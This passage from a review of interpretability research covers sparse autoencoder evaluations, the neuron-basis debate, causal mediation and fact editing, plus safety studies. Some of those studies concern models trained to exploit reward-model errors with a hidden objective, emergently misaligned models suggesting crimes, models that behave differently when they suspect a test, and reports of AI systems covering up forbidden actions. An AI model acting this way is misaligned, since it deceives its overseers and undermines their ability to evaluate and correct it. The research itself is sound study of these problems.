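Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check. They trained ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found real features, the ordinary SAEs should score much better.

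The ordinary SAEs hardly did better than the baselines. On interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAEs 0.90. For this score, one language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. On finding a single latent that detects a known concept, such as positive sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the ordinary SAEs 0.72. On editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing other facts about it, the baselines scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAEs 0.72. Even in reconstruction, the gap was only 0.79 against 0.85.

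Most of these near-ties come from a "soft-frozen" version, in which each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, so these SAEs could learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Concept detection barely declined, and in one comparison the fixed and trained versions both scored 0.70. With 73,728 latents, one will often match a concept by chance. Reconstruction and editing scores therefore reflect some learning, but good scores for detection or readable descriptions are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not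 a rejection of SAEs.

### Training the same dictionary twice

If the data determine a single dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs trained on the same data should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

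The SAEs shared 42% of their latents in the small model Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses features that a person would recognise. Older designs with the |z| penalty agreed more often than TopK, even though TopK did best with planted features.

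SAEs agree more when they are trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final level at 5 million. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the dictionaries will eventually agree if, among other conditions, the best possible dictionary is unique and training finds it. Neither condition is known to hold for a real model.

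Peng and colleagues found more agreement when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents. Their theory predicts this overlap, because a small dictionary should recover the most common features and a larger one should add rarer ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal component analysis usually shared none. Embedding models may have a more orderly structure than models that write text, and a larger dictionary offers more chances of a match. Still, Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents shared by all nine of their SAEs tended to be the ones that fired most often.

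So only the common features are fairly stable, which fits the results of the test with planted features. Stability is weaker evidence than a test with a known answer, because if two features always appear together in the data, every SAE may merge them into the same single feature, such as "sidewalktree".

### Did neurons need separating at all?

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. The block reads from the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes through the whole model, and adds its results back to it. Bricken and colleagues had turned to SAEs because the neurons in these blocks seemed too mixed to interpret. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition.

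That evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of the retrained model's were. This shows that, at least in one image model, mixed neurons can result from a poor architecture rather than a shortage of room.

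For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks apparently unrelated jobs usually develop from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But it is hard to decide what counts as one job. Given a history like this, a sympathetic judge could say that a neuron responding to an odd collection of things has a single job, and Cammarata himself says the percentages depend on how one defines a single job.

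*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made the case more testable. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

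The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because it is easy to tell the text that most strongly activates a neuron from random text, and nearly random SAE latents do well on a similar test. Repairing damage is harder, since the description has to capture something the model uses. However, the repair worked best for strong activations and provides less evidence about weak ones.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains, a neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In the simplest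 picture of superposition, a neuron that serves two unrelated features would therefore add some of both whenever it fires. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers.

This is better evidence against superposition in neurons than a list of what makes them fire, but it does not show that each neuron is a complete unit of meaning. The "John" neuron cannot distinguish the software from the evangelist, so other neurons must do that. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

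Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents. This removes one reason for preferring SAEs, but the individual parts of a sparse description can still be hard to understand.

### How many neurons does a model use?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, it measured how many of the most active neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in the model's error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about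 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

The study also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a group of neurons that is active on every token. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before the tokens reached those neurons. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

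None of this shows that neurons have mixed meanings. A larger model may use more neurons because it takes more details into account, and each neuron could still have one clear meaning. But the counts give reason to doubt that such neurons would make a model easy to read. Nobody can inspect 286,000 neurons for every token, so people would need software to summarise them and would then have to check the summaries.

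### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Superposition stores features in overlapping directions, which creates noise, and there would be too much noise if it happened everywhere. The residual stream also needs compression far more than the neurons do. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and they all write to a residual stream of 5,376 numbers. At most 5,376 directions can be at right angles to one another, so many of the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

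Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe a consequence of this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would pass through the narrow residual stream, so two unrelated features can appear strongly connected just because their directions overlap, although the model never uses the connection. Anthropic researchers had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected this kind of interference but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model small enough that they could examine such connections one by one.

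This position would reconcile much of the evidence. Clean neurons count against the reason Bricken and colleagues gave for applying SAEs to MLP activations, but not against applying them to the residual stream, as Korznikov and colleagues did. However, Linsefors argues mainly from considerations of noise and capacity, and overlapping output vectors do not by themselves show that the model combines only a few distinct features at a time.

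An SAE also assumes that features add up, and that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested both ideas by adding vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He found one vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. He also found two vectors that each produced one behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

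Hewitt used an algorithm to search for vectors with these effects, so they may look nothing like the activations that ordinary text produces. He replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" vector, and that there is no better reason to call vectors from SAEs natural. His results show that a model can respond to a direction in ways that an SAE's equations do not allow, but not how often this happens on ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

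## Did sparse autoencoders do useful safety work?

Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find causes of bad behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Simpler tools have mostly done better at detecting a concept that someone has already named, or at getting a model to express it. It is less clear whether simpler tools could also have led to the same discoveries, because few studies have compared methods on that kind of task.

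### From one layer to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a model with only one layer. In May 2024, Templeton and others at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and a month later Gao and others at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Anthropic also released a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers because its developers had increased the activation of a single latent. Some researchers hoped for a full list of a model's concepts, in which deception or dangerous knowledge would be easy to spot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks instead of discovering them one at a time.

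### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems such as catching deception, they should already help with easier ones. They tested this by trying to detect harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak disguised the request.

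The simple alternative was a linear probe, which computes w·x + b from an activation x and labels the request harmful if the result is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples. In Gemma 2 9B, w contains 3,584 numbers, so the probe can easily fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe on 20 SAE latents has only 20 weights. If the latents match the model's own concepts, a small set of them should capture harmful intent and little else, so the smaller probe should classify unfamiliar requests more accurately.

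The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained one of four jailbreaks. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Both sets included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could separate the harmful from the harmless prompts, even in the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind. On the unfamiliar prompts, however, they did clearly worse than the linear probe. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations, which closed about half the gap.

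Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. An activation x is the sum of its reconstruction x̂ and an error e, which is the part the SAE fails to reproduce, so a probe on x̂ can't use anything in e. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than the probe on x, so the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe on x was combining many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. They could not tell which, but in both cases the SAE was less useful for detecting harmful intent than a linear probe on the original activations.

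The SAE did help with something Smith and colleagues had not planned to test. Its latents showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the comparison. The linear probe therefore benefited from data that an SAE had helped to clean. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think they could have found the problem without an SAE given more time.

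A single task could be unusually bad for SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. It tested them under conditions that should favour them: few training examples, one label much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes beat other probes on some datasets. But adding them to a mix of methods did not consistently raise accuracy in any mix tested, as it should have if they captured something that other probes miss.

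### Steering towards a named concept

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. For example, a user might ask where to go today, and the concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judges whether the answer is fluent, responds to the question and includes the concept. To steer with an SAE, Wu and colleagues found the latent that best predicted the concept's presence and increased that latent's value.

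Telling the model to mention the concept worked better than steering it with the SAE, and so did fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of suitable examples. The benchmark also tested detection, using synthetic texts for 500 concepts, and four simple methods beat the SAE. Prompting is hard to beat in the steering test because developers train chatbots to follow instructions, but it's the right comparison because anyone who wants a chatbot to talk about a bridge can ask it to. Steering would be more useful where a model ignores an instruction or where the instruction would reveal that the model is being tested, but AxBench does not measure those cases.

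### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic tested SAEs on a less familiar task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, using invented documents describing those errors. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it.

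Three of the four teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

This is one of the few tests of SAEs on a language model where the right answer was known, though not to the teams in advance. It shows that SAEs can play a part in a successful audit, but not how much they added, because the three winning teams also had the training data, which contained descriptions of the errors the model had learned to exploit.

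### The "toxic persona"

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank first.

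Bad car advice and bank robbery have little in common, so it wasn't obvious what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues searched for it in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations, using part of the text from its pre-training.
2. They gave 44 test prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased.
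3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They interpreted those 10 by looking at the texts that activated them most.

The strongest latent was one the researchers named "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and in some cases its activation gave a warning before the ordinary test showed any misalignment. The researchers measured each latent's effect before working out what it represented, so they had not chosen the concept in advance.

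*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. Steering the original Gemma 3 27B with one latent, which responds to attempts to turn a chatbot "evil", made 62% of its answers misaligned. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting a latent for megalomaniacal declarations reduced the rate in the fine-tuned models to about 1%.

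The 62% rate does not show that the latent accounts for all of the damage done by fine-tuning. The experimenters could steer as strongly as they liked, provided no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The rate also comes from eight questions with 30 answers each, and some of the steered model's cruel suggestions came with a note that they were hypothetical.

A comparison with random latents is more informative. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues randomly chose 50 of the latents that fine-tuning had shifted most and steered them, choosing from the same set of steering strengths. On average, these latents produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the latents they had picked for their descriptions. The effect therefore depends on which latent one steers, although only about a fifth of the picked latents caused emergent misalignment.

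The replication also relied more on earlier findings than the original did. Most of the latents that shifted seemed unrelated to alignment, and the size of a latent's shift did not predict its effect in steering. So the researchers read the latents' descriptions and favoured themes that earlier work had linked to misalignment, such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. The replication confirms that such latents exist in other models and affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE would have helped someone find them without already knowing what to look for.

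Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these latents most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even though they activated the latents. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did cause it.

### Known and unknown concepts

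Peng and colleagues attribute this mixed record to whether the researcher already knew the relevant concept. In the tests that SAEs lost, the researcher began with a concept, such as basketball players or the Golden Gate Bridge, and needed a tool to detect or produce it. In the successes, the researcher was trying to find the concept. One of their examples is a study that used SAEs to find what makes people click on news headlines. "Surprise" is a familiar idea, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks. Simple methods need someone to supply the concept, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidates that people can rank by whatever interests them.

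In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda draws the same distinction from his team's experience at Google DeepMind. He found SAEs "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses nobody expected, but said that linear probes and steering vectors beat them when the concept was known.

For known concepts, Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't be the whole reason for the failure on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts because losing irrelevant information, such as a quirk of formatting, would have helped. The probes failed because the SAE also lost relevant information.

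The claim about unknown concepts fits the toxic persona well, but finding an unknown concept doesn't always require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for accidental patterns and poor labels in datasets, where nobody specifies the problem in advance. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results on the same problems.

SAEs may also have been unnecessary for finding personas. Vetter and colleagues cite several studies that found directions for personas or misalignment without them. In the OpenAI experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad advice, and the models' written reasoning, which can be read without special tools, sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or another character. Fixing the misalignment did not depend on identifying a persona either, since further training on about 200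 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

The difference between two models' activations is a single vector with no label. An SAE divided that vector among latents that people could read about and test one by one, which probably saved a lot of guesswork. But nobody has run the experiment that would settle whether it did, in which several teams investigate the same unexplained behaviour with equal time and data, and only some of them have an SAE.

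Sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features, so failing to find dangerous features with them is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Describing activations in words

Someone who uses an SAE still has to work out what each latent means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Each step of training works as follows:

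1. The researchers take an activation h from a middle or late layer of the model.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of h.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a guess, ĥ, and the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² measures the error.
4. An algorithm adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

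The two parts cannot learn this from scratch because the verbalizer at first writes nonsense, so the researchers began by training both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. The reconstructions then explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helped keep the descriptions readable.

This procedure doesn't reward a description for being true, so, as with SAEs, a good reconstruction score doesn't show that what an NLA writes is accurate. Its descriptions contain some false claims. For example, if a text mentions a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They used other methods to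 check their conclusions.

In one such case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language during Anthropic's pre-release testing. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user's first language as Russian. Nobody had proposed this before, and it led the researchers to faulty training data that confirmed it. Someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

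The researchers also looked for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. They had no way to check such a suspicion directly, so they compared situations where it should be more or less likely. The suspicion appeared in the NLA's descriptions more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports using the NLA to compare sets of conversations, though it doesn't show that any particular description is correct.

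Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden objective and had AI agents investigate it. Agents with an NLA found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents with the alternative tools. Unlike earlier agents, they could do this without the training data that had caused the misalignment. This removes the main difficulty in interpreting the original auditing game. However, the experiment still used a single model with a deliberately planted problem, which may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

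### Plain neurons as safety tools

An NLA requires two more language models and a round of reinforcement learning. Shone and Dunlap instead tried the model's own neurons, which need no extra training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons are therefore most useful when there are no labelled examples for training a linear probe, which is otherwise still the better choice.

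Neurons also helped with discovery. Shone and Dunlap took fine-tuned models with planted problems, including backdoors and emergent misalignment, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also applied it to "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

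These results weaken the argument that discovery requires an SAE, since studying neurons can also reveal a concept nobody named beforehand. But choosing the right neurons still relies on automatic descriptions that may be wrong.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They called their own results disheartening but said these alone would not have justified the decision. Other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and unlearning, and most of the successes with a clear comparison involved rather artificial tasks, such as recognising regular expressions (patterns used to search text). Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat the alternatives. They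 thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

By December 2025 the team had changed its approach more broadly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on concrete tasks. They advised researchers to try prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning first, and to design new methods only when those failed. In his talk, Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving its SAEs' scores without asking what the SAEs were good for.

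He also described a success that had impressed him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it could tell they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour again. They did this without a dictionary, using only the two prompts and a clear idea of what to look for.

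Anthropic explained its own change a year later and gave different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now favoured work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason was a series of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

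DeepMind's decision was thus partly a judgment of SAEs themselves, while Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work now needs. Work on SAEs has continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant from its fellowship programme, the turn-averaged SAE, and still described SAEs as "a valuable tool".

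## Did causal mediation analysis reveal how models produce their answers?

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In studies of people, the method depends on assumptions that researchers cannot fully check. Most of these assumptions are unnecessary for neural networks, because researchers can run the same input again with a single activation changed. They have used this to find parts of models that matter for particular answers. They have had more trouble showing what those parts do, and tracing where a model stores a fact has been almost no help in choosing where to edit the model to change that fact.

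### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease the drug treats. Pearl (2001) used this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* to define how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. He built on epidemiology work that James Robins and Sander Greenland published in 1992.

Write x = 1 for taking the drug and x = 0 for not taking it. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient would then take, and Y(x, z) is the outcome with treatment x and aspirin z. With E for the average over patients, the effects are

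total effect = E[Y(1, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

The direct effect is the change in patients' outcomes when they get the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as it would have led them to take.

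Here are some invented recovery rates:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30% | 35% |
| Drug | 40% | 65% |

If patients take aspirin only when they take the drug, the total effect is 65 − 30 = 35 percentage points. The direct effect is 40 − 30 = 10 points and the indirect effect is 35 − 30 = 5. These add up to 15, because the other 20 points appear only when the drug and the aspirin act together. Pearl showed that the two effects add up to the total in linear systems, but language models are not linear. A part of a model can therefore have a small indirect effect and still be important.

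Nobody can observe Y(1, Z(0)) in a patient, because once someone has taken the drug, we can't know how much aspirin they would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate the average only by assuming that, among patients who are alike in certain measured respects, the aspirin a patient would take untreated is unrelated to how that patient would respond to a given combination of drug and aspirin. Pearl noted that even randomising both the drug and the aspirin does not generally remove this problem. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that the drug must also have no side effect that influences both the mediator and the outcome. If the drug disturbed patients' sleep, and poor sleep made them take more aspirin and recover more slowly, the analysis would fail.

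With a network, researchers can compute the missing quantity by recording the mediator's activation in one run and inserting it into another, a technique known as activation patching. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that a sentence, unlike a patient, can go through every treatment. Researchers still have to choose which sentences to average over, and the result may not hold for others.

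### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to gender bias in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The researchers measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find the indirect effect through one part of the model, they kept the word "nurse" but gave that part the activation it had in the run with "man".

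They did this for neurons and for attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. On sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all of them. This suggests that the bias is concentrated in a few places. But many of the other heads reduced the effect, so ten well-chosen heads can match the total even when others also contribute to it.

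Measuring the effects of neurons one at a time can be misleading. Changing all of them together had an effect of 112, while their individual effects added up to only 4. The 20 missing points in the drug example are a smaller case of the same problem. Saliency maps had failed a comparison between trained and random models, but here a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of just 0.12 on the same sentences, which is good evidence that the bias came from training.

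### Where does a model keep a fact?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to look for the place where a model recalls a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives the right answer, "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
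2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token.

If P is the probability of the right answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the total effect in GPT-2 XL averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP blocks had much larger effects than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

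They tested this idea by rewriting facts. An MLP block ends by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treated W as a memory, in which a pattern of activations k that stands for a subject retrieves a vector v that holds what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they averaged k over several contexts. They then searched for a vector v that would make the model answer "Paris" while leaving its other predictions about the Space Needle much as they were. Finally, they changed the matrix to

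W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the patterns that usually reach the matrix, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v and the current output, Wk. The formula makes W′k exactly v and disturbs the other memories as little as possible. Meng and colleagues called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

On a standard test, ROME inserted the new fact 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded 99.6% of the time, so success at inserting a fact is weak evidence about where the model stored the old one. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues found that ROME was better than the other methods tested at making an edit hold for rephrased questions without altering related facts.

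### Tracing did not help with editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers.

Facts were not easier to edit at the layers where causal tracing found stronger effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for the ROME editing method, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits to layers 4 to 9 also changed many facts that tracing had located in other layers.

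Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in editing success. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task that they had designed to resemble tracing, with noise in the prompt.

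Their explanation is that each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another. Tracing shows which activations carry the information in a normal run, but not where an edit would have the desired effect. Tracing was still of some use, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name, which tracing had identified, than at other tokens. However, Hase and colleagues warn that many studies confirm a location by showing that edits there work, which may be very weak evidence.

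### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain a complete behaviour. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

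They worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced its activation with one from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths to later parts of the model. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered along that path. They then looked for the heads that influenced that head, and so on. The result was a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are as follows:

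1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and pass on the position of its first appearance.
2. Others use this information at the end of the sentence to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
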